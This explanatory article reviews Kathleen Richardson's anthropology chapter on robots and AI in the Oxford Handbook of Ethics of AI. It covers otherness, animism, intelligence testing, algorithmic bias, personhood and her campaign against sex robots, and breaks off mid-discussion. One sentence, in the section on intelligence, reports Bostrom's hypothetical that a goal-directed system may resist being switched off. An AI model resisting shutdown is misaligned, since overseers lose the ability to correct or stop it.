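# Kathleen Richardson's "The Complexity of Otherness" in the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI

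## The chapter, its author and the handbook

"The Complexity of Otherness: Anthropological Contributions to Robots and AI" is a book chapter by Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies robots and the people who build them. It is chapter 29 (pages 555 to 569) of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by the law professors Markus Dubber and Frank Pasquale and the neurosurgeon Sunit Das. Oxford University Press published the handbook on 9 July 2020 and a paperback in 2021. Judging by its subtitle, the chapter is about what anthropology can offer the debate about intelligent machines.

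The chapter has six divisions: an introduction (pages 555–58), robots (558–59), intelligence (559–61), algorithms (561–65), personhood (565–68) and the conclusions (568–69). Although robots come first in the subtitle, the section on them is the shortest in the chapter's body, at little more than a page, while the one on algorithms runs to about four. This account of the chapter is based on the handbook's index, Richardson's own list of further readings and her other works, not on the chapter's full text. The index is a good guide to the people and topics she names on each page, but not to what she says about them. Its entry for "otherness", the main word of her title, lists only pages 331 to 336, which are in Mark Kingwell's chapter on whether sentient AIs are persons.

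The index entries for the introduction cluster on page 556, where Richardson names the anthropologists Margaret Mead, Gregory Bateson and Lucy Suchman. Mead and Bateson took part in the Macy Conferences, the meetings of the 1940s and early 1950s at which mathematicians, engineers and social scientists developed cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Suchman worked for the copier company Xerox, where she watched how people used its machines. The index also lists ableism and heteronormativity (the assumption that everyone is, or ought to be, heterosexual) on page 556, and the virtual world Second Life on that page and the next. The names would fit an argument that anthropologists were present when computing began and are not latecomers to AI, but a list of names isn't enough to tell whether Richardson makes that argument.

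The editors wanted a reading list of about ten titles from each contributor, and Richardson gave thirteen. Asterisks mark them in the handbook's online companion, C4eJournal's *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*. Faculty and students at the University of Toronto added the other works under her chapter, several of them from 2021. About half of Richardson's thirteen are ethnographies, studies by someone who spent a long time among a group of people and wrote down how they live. Tom Boellstorff, for instance, spent two years among the residents of Second Life. The list also has Clifford Geertz's 1973 essay on "thick description", the ethnographer's practice of recording what an act means to the people involved as well as the act itself. A thick description of a wink might say that a man closed one eye to let his friend in on a joke.

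### Otherness, personhood, social robots and animism

Otherness is a being's status as distinct from oneself, whether one treats it as an equal or as an inferior. Suppose a family from abroad moves in next door. Some neighbours find its cooking and holidays strange but invite it to dinner anyway, while others talk about "those people" and keep their children away. All of them see the family as other, but only those who keep away treat it as inferior. Both attitudes have a long and sometimes uncomfortable history in anthropology, which took shape in the late nineteenth century largely as a Western study of non-Western peoples. That history gives an anthropologist some reason to use the term when engineers start to build machines meant to keep people company.

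Personhood is the status of being a person, and it may be moral, legal or social. Something can have one of these statuses without the others. A limited company can own a van and be sued when the van hits someone, so the law counts it as a person, but nobody thinks that dissolving it is murder. People disagree about whether robots are persons or things. *Persons or Things*, an essay on the role of robots in society, considers whether a robot is an object that people may use or even abuse, or could be "a kind of socially significant other". The terms "other" and "person" are close in meaning here, because calling a robot an other in the full sense already treats it as something like a person.

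A social robot is a machine designed to interact with people as a companion, helper or partner. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal that care home residents stroke and talk to. A robot vacuum cleaner is not a social robot, even if the household has named it. Naming it is an example of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) treat anthropomorphism as a key notion for understanding social robots.

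Animism goes further than anthropomorphism. It means treating non-human things as alive or as persons. A driver who pleads with an old car does it for half a minute and feels silly afterwards, but people in many societies seriously treat rivers, animals or sacred objects as persons, and have settled ways of doing so. Dörrenbächer, Hassenzahl and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Designing Meaningful Relationships with Robots* that Western culture tends to keep the living apart from the non-living, "the Who from the What". Richardson has written about machines that blur this distinction. Her essay *Technological Animism: The Uncanny Personhood of Humanoid Machines* came out in a volume whose other chapters concern souls in southwest China and spirit mediums in Cuba and Brazil. This fits her method of studying laboratories with the tools that anthropologists first used on religion and kinship.

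### From the MIT laboratories to the campaign

Richardson took her doctorate in social anthropology at Cambridge and did her fieldwork at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she watched researchers make robots. She began in May 2003, according to the description of the Korean edition of her first book, *The Anthropology of Robots and AI*. Afterwards she held a British Academy fellowship at University College London and studied the use of robots in therapy for autistic children, according to *Kathleen Richardson*, a short biography from Aarhus University.

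Richardson's work at MIT led to her book *An Anthropology of Robots and AI: Annihilation Anxiety and Machines* (2015), which follows the robot from the "worker" of the 1920s to the "social" machine of the 2000s. The worker robot began on the stage in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that gave us the word "robot", in which artificial labourers rise against the people who manufacture them. The makers of the social robots in MIT's laboratories reimagine the robot as a companion, a friend or a therapeutic agent. Richardson argues that fiction contributed to this change, because roboticists draw on the stories they know in the machines they try to build.

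This history describes what people have wanted robots to be rather than what robots do. Factories kept using robot arms after laboratories turned to faces and voices. But the change in ambitions matters for ethics, because a worker robot raises questions about labour and revolt, while a companion robot raises the question of what the person gets from the relationship and who else might have provided it.

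That second worry has grown in her work. The conclusion of the 2015 book was already titled "Loving the Attachment Wounded Robot", using psychology's term for the bond between a child and the people who care for it. In *The Politics of Love*, a statement on her website, Richardson describes her subject as "technologies developed as relational substitutes" and blames their appeal on a worldwide crisis of attachment between people. A second book, *Challenging Sociality*, on robots, autism and attachment, came out in 2018. She published *Sex Robots: The End of Love* in 2025, according to *Kathleen Richardson*, another short biography, from TU Wien.

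The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who later wrote the handbook's opening chapter, heard Richardson speak in 2015. Bryson (2015) described her as an anthropologist concerned with the violence that humans do to each other, who saw attitudes towards robots as one case of it. Bryson liked the talk overall but objected to Richardson's use of the verb "make" for both children and robots. Bryson argued that parents produce a child, keep it alive and educate it, but do not author it. Unlike a robot's designer, they cannot decide how many limbs it has, or whether it gets tentacles or wheels.

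This is right about design, and it matters for responsibility, because somebody chose the robot's features and can be asked why. But anthropologists have a reason for the usage that Bryson disliked. They often describe a person as made over years by relatives and institutions, through naming, feeding and schooling, and "make" in that sense doesn't require a design. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A year later, Richardson herself warned at the ideacity conference against "confusing the qualities of humans and machines", as Everything Zoomer's *Could We Confuse Qualities of Humans and Machines?* (2016) reported. The magazine's writer suspected that she was working against the direction of technology, which was advancing regardless. That is a prediction about what companies will build, and it doesn't settle whether they should build it.

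By then she was best known for the Campaign Against Sex Robots, which she founded in 2015. Her De Montfort University staff profile, *Professor Kathleen Richardson*, lists her as both the campaign's director and a member of DREAM, a Europe-wide project to develop robot-enhanced therapy for children with autism. Her membership of DREAM complicates the impression the campaign could give that she rejects robots for intimate or caring purposes altogether. The profile gives her title as Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI, in the School of Computer Science and Informatics. She is an anthropologist working among computer scientists, and her position in the handbook is roughly the same.

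### The editors' design

The handbook grew out of a workshop series, "Ethics of AI in Context", at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, which Dubber directs. The editors had the idea late in 2017 and wrote to contributors in the summer of 2018. The handbook has 44 chapters and nearly 900 pages. Dubber told Zulak (2020), in *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI'*, that he liked the format because it lets editors shape the canon of a field as well as define it, and bring in scholars nobody had thought of as central.

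The words "in context" dropped out of the title, but the approach stayed. In their *Editors' Preface* (2020), Dubber, Pasquale and Das call it contextual in four senses:

- Ethical analysis of AI stands beside other ways of judging and steering conduct, such as law, regulation, philosophy and policy.
- AI stands beside related technologies, among them machine learning, big data and robotics.
- The conversation takes in the social sciences, the humanities and the professions as well as computer science.
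- Every participant in the business of AI is open to criticism, from technical experts and venture capitalists to officials and the general public.

The handbook has an anthropology chapter because its editors wanted more disciplines, and their broad view of technology allows the chapter to be as much about robots as about AI. The editors told readers that they wanted each chapter to be a freestanding essay giving an original, critical and accessible account of the debate in its domain, and that the volume was meant to be more forward-looking than a literature review. Richardson could hardly have surveyed robots, intelligence, algorithms and personhood in fifteen pages, so it is fairer to judge the chapter as an argument with examples than to criticize it for the studies it leaves out.

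The 44 chapters fall into five parts. Part I introduces the subject, and Part II compares ethics with other means of governing AI, such as professional norms and technical standards. Part III covers concepts that apply across technologies, including transparency, responsibility and consent. Part V covers applications, from transport and medicine to the military and migration.

Richardson's chapter is in Part IV, "Perspectives and Approaches". Nine of the part's thirteen chapters cover disciplines (computer science, engineering, cognitive science, economics, statistics, the humanities, philosophy, anthropology and design) and four cover regions (the Global South, East Asia, the Middle East and Europe). The editors said they wanted to show how different disciplines talk about the ethics of AI, and so widen the range of disciplines that take part. An early table of contents from Oxford University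 Press lists Richardson's chapter under its full title, but the chapters around it have working titles such as "Engineering", "Economics" and "Statistics". Some contributors seem to have started from little more than the name of their field.

The Oxford handbook gave anthropology only one chapter, though in 2020 that was a real opportunity for the discipline. Anthropologists have since produced their own reference works on AI. The *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 495 pages long, and in August 2026 the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology published an entry by Cearns (2026), *Artificial intelligence*.

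Other contributors to the Oxford volume also write about relationships between people and machines. David Gunkel's philosophy chapter, directly before Richardson's, is about the moral standing of machines, and Ron Chrisley approaches robots from cognitive science. Judith Donath's chapter 3, "Ethical Issues in Our Relationship with Artificial Entities", discusses chatbots and companion robots, sentience, and how artificial beings reflect human society. John Danaher's chapter 21, "Sexuality", covers AI and sexual identity, apps that track people's sex lives, and whether a person and a robot could love each other. So the editors gave the topic of Richardson's campaign to someone else, though she also brings up sex robots on pages 561 and 562 of her own chapter, where the discussion moves from intelligence to algorithms.

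## Who is treated as other in robots, intelligence and algorithms

Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were part of cybernetics from the start. Both went to a small meeting on feedback in New York in 1942, and Mead later recalled being so excited that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth until the meeting ended. A medical foundation funded the ten Macy conferences between 1946 and 1953, where a larger group discussed the same ideas.

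Feedback gave Bateson a way to explain a puzzle from his fieldwork in New Guinea. Among the Iatmul people, one group's boasting drew more boasting from its rivals, which drew more again, and he wondered why this did not break up villages. Engineers called a self-reinforcing process like this positive feedback, and a self-correcting one, such as a thermostat turning off the heating, negative feedback. Bateson later reinterpreted an Iatmul ceremony, in which men dress as women and women as men, as negative feedback.

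Cearns explains that early cybernetics defined an intelligent system as one that could detect a departure from its goal and correct it. This definition drew on a Cold War hope of managing complex systems centrally, and by it a thermostat differs from a person only in degree. Mead and Bateson's involvement in early cybernetics is good evidence that anthropology has a long history with computing, but they took part more as participants than as critics.

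Lucy Suchman, whom Richardson also names, is closer to a critic. Her book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* examines how people come to treat humans and machines as alike or different, and what follows from that. It sets aside whether a humanlike machine is really alive. People who store or repair a robot soon find out how much human work keeps it going, though it may look independent while it walks about.

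Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist of Japan, asks what sort of society people build robots for. In 2007 the Japanese government published a plan called *Innovation 25*, which included a story about an imaginary household in 2025, with a conventional family of a married couple, their two children and the grandparents living with a robot. Robertson's *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2017), as C4eJournal summarises it, argues that the way people in Japan imagine and build robots reinforces the usual sex roles, the political and economic order and a particular idea of the "normal" body. That would explain why the index places ableism and heteronormativity one page before the mention of her name.

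Robertson has also written about Paro, the robot seal. In 2010 a Japanese mayor gave Paro its own entry in the family register, which is normally for Japanese citizens and excludes foreign residents. The gesture was ceremonial, but it gave a machine a mark of belonging that a foreign cleaner in a care home might not be able to get. Robertson told CaMP Anthropology that both roboticists and anthropologists must guard against hyping "gee-whiz robots".

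### One god, many spirits

The index entries for the chapter's short section on robots include World War I and monotheism. The section probably mentions the war in connection with Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which he wrote in 1920. The monotheism entry suggests a familiar comparison with animism. In Judaism, Christianity and Islam, God alone gives life, so a person who makes a humanlike being is taking on God's role. In *Frankenstein* and many versions of the golem legend, the creature turns on its maker. In an animist tradition, trees, stones and tools may already have spirits, and a robot is one more thing that might have one. On this account, people in Japan are relaxed about robots because of Shinto, the country's indigenous religion.

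Robertson has made this argument herself. In a 2010 article she wrote that vital forces called *kami* are present in everything, including dolls and cars, and that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, objects that this mistakes a modern idea for an ancient one. Very little is known about early Shinto. The picture of it as a peaceful nature religion owes much to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who were looking for a national identity, and Gygi argues that this picture now helps the government promote Japan as a robot kingdom.

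Some of the standard examples used to link Shinto with robots are also weak evidence. Writers on the subject often cite a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama, but it was a Buddhist machine. The people behind it told a journalist that it never missed an anniversary and that the service was free. Factories held consecration ceremonies for their robots in the early 1980s but stopped once robots were too common to be a novelty. If workers had believed that every robot was alive, later robots should have mattered to them as much as the first.

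Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive, but thinks that people make them so, by methods that can be studied. A Buddhist statue becomes a real presence of the Buddha through an "eye-opening" ceremony, yet nobody expects it to move. When a priest in 1082 saw a statue step down from its altar and walk ahead of him, he stopped in astonishment. Things can also seem alive when they resist us, as when a shoelace snaps. Gygi borrows the phrase "vehicular animism" for the way Western drivers treat their cars.

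The objection seems right about why people behave this way, but it doesn't change the fact that they do. Cearns describes a memorial service in Japan for more than a hundred robot dogs, at which a priest chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort their spirits. That too was a Buddhist rite, and the engineers had set out to strengthen the dogs' "sense of life". Ritual and design explain much of this behaviour without any ancient belief that everything is alive.

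Richardson's phrase "technological animism" need not depend on the stereotype either. She did her fieldwork in American laboratories, and her essay's subtitle includes the phrase "uncanny personhood" to describe humanoid machines. Roboticists use "uncanny" for the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. A person who was simply at home with robot spirits wouldn't feel that unease. "Technological animism" seems meant for people who half treat a machine as a person and are uncomfortable about it, in Boston as much as in Tokyo. It is unclear whether she uses the term in the handbook, since the index lists techno-animism and Shinto only for Danit Gal's chapter on East Asia.

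The image of the robot as a foreigner also appears in the West. David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), compared the arrival of lifelike robots to "hordes of people from a hitherto-unknown and far-off land". Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* notes that the comparison came easily to Levy and caused little controversy compared with the book's claims about gender. Because the comparison leads readers to imagine machines by thinking of immigrants, it also brings in whatever they already feel about immigrants.

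### How a measure of intelligence ranks people

Three books appear together on page 560: Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* (1994), Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). All three arrange minds along a line, though the first is about people and the other two are about machines. Herrnstein and Murray argued that IQ predicts an American's income and schooling better than the parents' social class does, and that genes probably explain part of the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans. Kurzweil charted the computing power that a thousand dollars would buy as it passed the level of an insect's brain, then a mouse's, then a human's. Bostrom drew a scale on which the village idiot and Einstein stand close together, with a lot of room above them.

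IQ tests are designed to rank people. Test-makers try the questions on a large sample of people, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) at 15, and then compare each new result with that sample. A score of 115 means someone did better than about 84 per cent of the sample. If everyone improved by the same amount and the test-makers drew a new sample, the scores would stay the same. There is nothing sinister in this. A race also ranks people, and neither ranking measures what the ability is worth.

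Ranking people by intelligence score becomes harmful when the ranking is treated as a measure of their worth or of what they deserve. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, whom the state's experts had classed as feeble-minded, based partly on an intelligence test. *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) describes how eugenicists, who wanted to control which people had children, used early tests against ethnic minorities and other marginalized groups. It adds that employers and schools still use such measures.

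*The Bell Curve* revived an old dispute about how much follows from heritability. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had given the standard reply years earlier. In his example, someone plants half of a handful of mixed seed in good soil and the other half in poor soil. Within each plot, the differences in height are due to the seeds' genes, because the soil is the same throughout. The difference between the two plots is due entirely to the soil. So even if IQ is strongly heritable within a group, that doesn't explain why two groups differ.

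Richardson's guide through this history is the philosopher Stephen Cave. Her reading list includes his 2019 keynote "Intelligence as Ideology", in which, according to Parrish and McNeil (2019), he urged the audience to consider whether their use of the concept reinforced privilege or legitimized oppression. He published the fuller argument the next year in *The Problem with Intelligence*. It can be set out like this:

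1. Calling people intelligent does more than describe them. It praises them, and often implies that they are fit to decide for others.
2. Powerful groups have used the concept to justify their position. Cave's cases are patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism.
3. The concept still carries these associations.
4. Research on AI takes its name and many of its ambitions from that concept.
5. The associations therefore affect how people think about AI, its risks and its opportunities.

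The second step is the best supported. The third needs more evidence, because words do lose their old associations and Cave supports it mostly with five present-day effects. He suggests, for example, that treating intelligence as the supreme human quality makes the technology industry less diverse, and that people fear superintelligence because they are used to thinking that the cleverest should rule. A history of the concept makes these causal claims plausible, but establishing them would require studying hiring or people's fears directly.

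A bad history does not make a concept useless. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of regression, which medical researchers use every day without sharing his views. Likewise, an engineer who reports that a model solves 80 per cent of a set of problems has measured something. C4eJournal's summary of the keynote goes too far when it calls intelligence impossible to measure reliably. IQ tests are quite reliable in the technical sense, because people who take one twice tend to get similar scores. Critics have a better case on validity, which is whether the score measures what we mean by intelligence.

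Replacing "intelligence" with a drier phrase such as "ability to reach goals" can show whether the history matters in a given argument. Bostrom's main worry still makes sense after the change. A system that is very good at reaching its goals may resist being switched off, whether or not anyone admires it, because it can't reach them once it is off. But Cave's criticism does apply to arguments such as "the more intelligent should govern the less intelligent", which becomes implausible after the change because nobody thinks that skill at reaching one's own goals gives a person a right to rule.

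### Woman as the other

On page 561, Richardson introduces Simone de Beauvoir, who argued in *The Second Sex* (1949) that men have treated themselves as the standard human being and woman as "the Other", defined by how she differs from them. De Beauvoir took the idea of the other partly from Hegel, for whom, as Philosophies of Life puts it, the self needs an other to establish its own identity. Normally this works in both directions. A traveller who finds the locals strange soon discovers that they find the traveller strange too. De Beauvoir asked why this had not happened between the sexes, and why women had so often accepted men's view that men were the standard and women the exception.

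Her work fits the title best of all those in this part of the chapter. It also links the cases that follow, since each involves a technology whose makers treated one kind of person as the norm.

The first case is "Lena", a picture that engineers used as a standard test image for decades. In 1973 Alexander Sawchuk, an engineer at the University of Southern California, needed a photograph to test image processing, and he and his colleagues scanned part of a *Playboy* centrefold of the Swedish model Lena Söderberg. Critics objected to making a centrefold part of an engineer's education, not to how the software performed on women. In 2024 the IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting papers that used the image. The index lists Söderberg and Sawchuk, whose name it gets slightly wrong, on the same two pages as *Playboy*, which confirms that this is the case in question. *The Stepford Wives*, in which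 the men of an American suburb replace their wives with obedient machines, also appears on page 562.

Women's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, was forgotten. Women made up about three-quarters of the staff, and some of them operated Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. Official secrecy hid everyone's work there, but women lost more recognition because of it. Mar Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* (2017), which Richardson also draws on, uses government files and company archives to trace women's role in British computing. They were central to it from the war until the 1960s, when the work gained status and employers began to want men for it. The resulting shortage of skilled staff did lasting damage to the country's computer industry.

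An entry for African American women covers pages 562 and 563. It may refer to the Black women who calculated flight paths for NASA and its predecessor, whom most Americans first heard of through the 2016 book and film *Hidden Figures*. It could equally belong with the next topic, two products that failed on Black users.

### From exclusion to error

In 2009 two shop workers posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard webcam that was meant to follow the user's face. It followed the white worker's face but not her Black colleague's. The company replied that the software relied on the contrast in brightness between the eyes and the cheeks, and worked less well in poor light. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of two Black friends as gorillas. Google apologized and blocked the label, and journalists who tested the app in 2018 and 2023 found that it still did not identify gorillas.

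Richardson probably found both examples in the work of Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI, whom the index lists for the page where they appear. Crawford used both in a 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", where she argued that AI will reflect its creators' values, so it matters who they are.

This type of error still occurs, though products as old as the 2009 webcam are not a fair basis for judging current systems. In December 2025, it became public that the National Physical Laboratory had tested the face-search software on Britain's national police database. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the software produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people, and especially often for Black women.

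Crawford's argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that computing pushed out or forgot women and minorities, and Hicks's archives support it well. The second is that their absence causes errors in the systems. The webcam doesn't settle that, because it could have failed for several reasons. The designers may have had too few dark-skinned faces in their data, tested it only on one another, or picked a method that depends too much on lighting. A more diverse team might have caught any of these problems, but a better test plan might have caught them too.

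*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), listed by C4eJournal, describes an experiment in which Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 machine-learning engineers write prediction programs. Most of the biased predictions came from biased training data, and reminding engineers that bias was possible could work almost as well as de-biasing the algorithms. The researchers found no sign that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs than their colleagues. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same mistakes, so combining predictions from different groups improved the result.

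This counts against the simple version of the second claim, that a programmer's identity shows up in the code. It doesn't refute a broader version, because the researchers gave the engineers their data. In a company, somebody chooses the data and decides when the product is good enough to sell, and it may matter who makes those decisions. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist on Richardson's list, saw something similar while working with a team that built software to explain migraine to patients. The program told patients largely what neurologists thought they should know, although interviews had shown that patients wanted to know other things.

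Timnit Gebru's "Race and Gender", chapter 13 of the handbook, also discusses much of this. According to Dubber and colleagues' index, Gebru too begins with the science of ranking people, including an early essay called *The Negro's Place in Nature*, and discusses an IBM aptitude test in covering the exclusion of women from programming. Gebru, a computer scientist, then examines the systems themselves in much more detail than Richardson does, covering predictive policing, hiring software, translation and face analysis.

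One of Gebru's examples is *Gender Shades* (2018), her study with Joy Buolamwini of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would have hidden how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women. Gebru's chapter has stronger evidence for the second claim than Richardson's, and is the better choice for a reader with time for only one of them on that subject.

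Richardson's discipline is more useful for understanding what the makers think they are doing. On page 564 she turns to Stefan Helmreich, who studied researchers in artificial life, a field whose programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. According to C4eJournal's summary, his *Silicon Second Nature* argues that these scientists saw themselves as masculine gods of the worlds they had made, and carried old religious ideas about gender, kinship and race into their research. He did much of his fieldwork in Santa Fe, New Mexico, a town with a large trade in Native American art. That may be why the index lists indigenous art and culture for the same page, along with Steve Jobs, Palo Alto and Oracle.

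## Personhood, property and human relationships

The chapter turns to personhood on page 565, where it refers to the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. The amendment, ratified in 1868, overturned that ruling and promised "any person" the equal protection of the laws. It did less for women, since the Court held in 1875 that citizenship did not give them the right to vote. In 1886, before oral argument in a railway tax case, the Chief Justice announced that all the justices believed that equal protection applied to corporations.

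This history is relevant to Richardson's writing about treating people as things and things as people. According to C4eJournal's summary of a 2021 paper by Negri, supporters of legal personhood for robots often cite the company as a precedent, and Negri warns of the risks in that comparison.

### Owning oneself

In 1962 the political theorist C. B. Macpherson gave the name "possessive individualism" to an assumption he found in Hobbes, Locke and other seventeenth-century English writers. They assumed that each person owns himself and his abilities and owes society nothing for them. The idea is attractive because it makes slavery a kind of theft, but it also turns a person's abilities into goods. A weaver who owns her strength and skill can sell them by the day, and if freedom is a form of ownership, it becomes hard to say what she should not be able to sell.

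Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist who worked in Papua New Guinea, thought this picture poorly described the people she knew there. In *The Gender of the Gift* (1988) she described Melanesian persons as "dividuals", composed of their relationships with others. One of her examples is pig-keeping in Mount Hagen, where a husband clears the land, his wife grows the sweet potatoes and feeds the pigs, and he then gives the pigs away in a ceremonial exchange that wins him prestige. Strathern argued that neither spouse had been the pig's sole owner, so he had not taken it from her, as anyone who believes that workers own what they make would conclude. The pig was a product of their marriage, and giving it away turns one relationship into another. She did not deny that Hagen men dominate women, but she rejected the theft of women's labour as the explanation.

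Another anthropologist, Edward LiPuma, objected that the contrast was too sharp, since Melanesians also act as individuals and Westerners also owe much of who they are to other people. His objection helps Richardson's argument, which depends on the relational view being true of Westerners as well as Melanesians.

Marx's "constant capital" is the money a business spends on machines and materials. Suppose a loom costs £10,000 and wears out after 10,000 metres of cloth. On Marx's account, it passes only £1 of value to each metre. A weaver paid £80 a day might add £120 of value a day, and the owner keeps the difference. Most economists now reject the theory of value behind this, and a robot's owner can make a profit. But Marx's distinction classes every robot as constant capital, like the loom, however lifelike it is. Marx also observed that a slave-owner pays for a worker much as a manufacturer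 pays for equipment.

Richardson also names the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who argued in 1982 that some possessions are bound up with who a person is. Insurance money makes up for a ring stolen from a jeweller, but not for a stolen wedding ring that someone has worn for forty years. Radin later argued that people may give some things but should not trade them on an open market, because trading them leads everyone to think of them as goods. She cautiously proposed legalizing the sale of sex while forbidding middlemen and advertising, because a ban hurts poor women who have few other ways to earn money.

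Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, questioned the boundaries that all these writers rely on. Her "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) uses the cyborg, part human and part machine, to argue that the lines between human and animal, and between organism and machine, no longer hold. She welcomed this because people had long used such lines to keep women on the side of nature. In *When Species Meet* (2008), she wrote about dogs, including her own, and added to Marx's terms "encounter value", which is what living beings gain from meeting one another. The handbook's index lists both works as films and also credits Haraway with *The Six Million Dollar Man*, a 1970s television series about an astronaut rebuilt with machine parts.

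An entry for page 567 pairs the dividual with the cyborg, so Richardson probably compared them. Both are alternatives to the self-contained individual, but Strathern's dividual is made of ties to other people, while Haraway's cyborg is made partly of machinery. Richardson is unlikely to have treated them as equals, because elsewhere she discusses Haraway's manifesto as an example of a posthumanism that devalues the person.

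### Richardson's argument

Three of Richardson's other works, an article on the philosopher Martin Buber, a paper against David Levy and her 2025 book, together contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People become persons through mutual relationships with other people.
2. A machine cannot take part in a mutual relationship.
3. Cultures that treat people as property have accustomed their members to one-sided relationships, so machine substitutes seem acceptable to them.
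4. Such substitutes therefore cannot supply what lonely people lack, and they make it easier to treat people as things.

The chapter has material for some of these claims. Strathern's work supports the claim about how persons form, and the work of Macpherson, Marx and Radin is relevant to the idea of people as property. The claim about machines has the least visible support, because the index has no entries for Buber, attachment or David Levy.

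Buber's *I and Thou* distinguishes "I-It" relations, in which a person uses or experiences the other, from "I-Thou" relations, in which the two meet and each affects the other. In *The human relationship in the ethics of robotics*, Richardson (2017) argues that social robotics offers only I-It relations. In her view, its builders start from a solitary self, like that of Descartes's "I think", and then try to add relationships.

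Richardson's evidence that people need other people comes from infancy, and it varies in strength. She discusses children said to have been raised by wolves or leopards, but admits that these stories are notoriously hard to verify. One survey of 31 cases gave ages for only four of the children. Harry Harlow's experiments are stronger evidence. He took infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them a wire figure with a feeding bottle and another covered in cloth. They fed from the wire figure and spent the rest of their time on the cloth one, and when they later met other monkeys they were distressed and aggressive. The experiments are more unsettling than Richardson makes them, because the monkeys did become attached to an object, which comforted them but did not teach them how to live with other monkeys.

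A Romanian study that Richardson doesn't discuss is stronger evidence still, since it concerns children. In the early 2000s, researchers in Bucharest randomly chose which children in institutions would go to foster families. By the age of four and a half, the fostered children scored about eight points higher on IQ tests than those who stayed in the institutions. None of this shows that an adult with friends is worse off for talking to a robot. Richardson thinks it is reasonable to extend the point to the whole of life, as Buber did, but the evidence is much better for infants than for everyone else.

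Richardson has two reasons for denying that machines can take part. One is that there is no person there to relate to. The makers of Pepper, a humanoid robot launched in Japan, said that it was happy when people praised it and frightened when the lights went down, and she calls this "mechanical sociality". *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* likewise describes bonds with robots as one-way, though they have been strong enough to lead to funerals for bomb-detecting robots on the battlefield.

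Her other reason, that robots are commodities and can never be anything else, is weaker. Slaves were commodities too, and Richardson, in *Sex Robot Matters* (2017), insists that they were never the "living tools" Aristotle took them for. If a person can wrongly be classed as property, then the fact that a robot is property can't show that it is only a thing. Her proof that slaves were not tools is that they resisted, but a slave too frightened to resist was just as much a person.

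Buber is also an awkward ally for Richardson, because he wrote that he could have an I-Thou relation with a tree without supposing that it had a soul. Richardson quotes his line "Relation is mutual" and reads it as requiring two parties who can both respond as persons do. That requirement is sensible for friendship or love, but it is stricter than Buber's own.

### Levy and the buying of sex

In *Love and Sex with Robots*, Levy drew explicit parallels between paying prostitutes and buying sex robots. Richardson accepted the comparison in *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, her 2015 position paper for the campaign, and argued that prostitution treats only the buyer as a subject, someone whose feelings matter, and the seller as a thing. She quoted men who buy sex, including one who said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". A robot modelled on this relationship would reproduce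 it without another person's feelings for the buyer to disregard.

Levy had suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson replied that dolls and vibrators were already on sale and had not done so. She cited figures showing that the share of men who had ever paid for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000, while the internet was spreading. The rise is evidence against the hope that substitutes replace buying sex, but it doesn't show that they increase it, since much else changed in the 1990s.

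Richardson's later work treats prostitution as one case of "property relations", which she defines to include every economic, political, ethical and cultural system "where people and things are interchangeable". In *Sex Robots*, Richardson (2025) places sex robots inside such a system, in which "egocentric Man", cut off from woman, shapes the machines. Caon (2026), in *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, describes the book as built on three pronouns: an egocentric I, an undifferentiated we, and the I-you attachment that Richardson wants instead. Outside radical feminism, the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organization, called the book's warnings timely.

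The definition is too broad. When a man marries in Mount Hagen, his relatives give pigs and shell valuables to the bride's relatives. This exchange seems to fit the definition of a property relation, because people and things stand in for one another, but Strathern wrote her book to show that such gifts are not sales. Radin's distinction between giving and selling might fix the definition. If the chapter uses it this way, its argument is better than the version on Richardson's website.

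A labour shortage could also explain why people accept machine substitutes. In her article on Buber, Richardson cites a forecast that Europe would be short of 20.8 million people of working age. A government that cannot find enough carers has a reason to buy robots, whatever its citizens believe about property. In a 2012 survey that she also cites, 60 per cent of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and disabled people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their culture had already made such machines seem acceptable.

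The best-known reply to the campaign is Danaher, Earp and Sandberg's *Should we campaign against sex robots?* They reconstruct Richardson's case as an argument from analogy: prostitution is wrong because it treats the seller as an object, people are modelling sex robots on prostitution, and so sex robots are wrong too. They find three faults in this argument.

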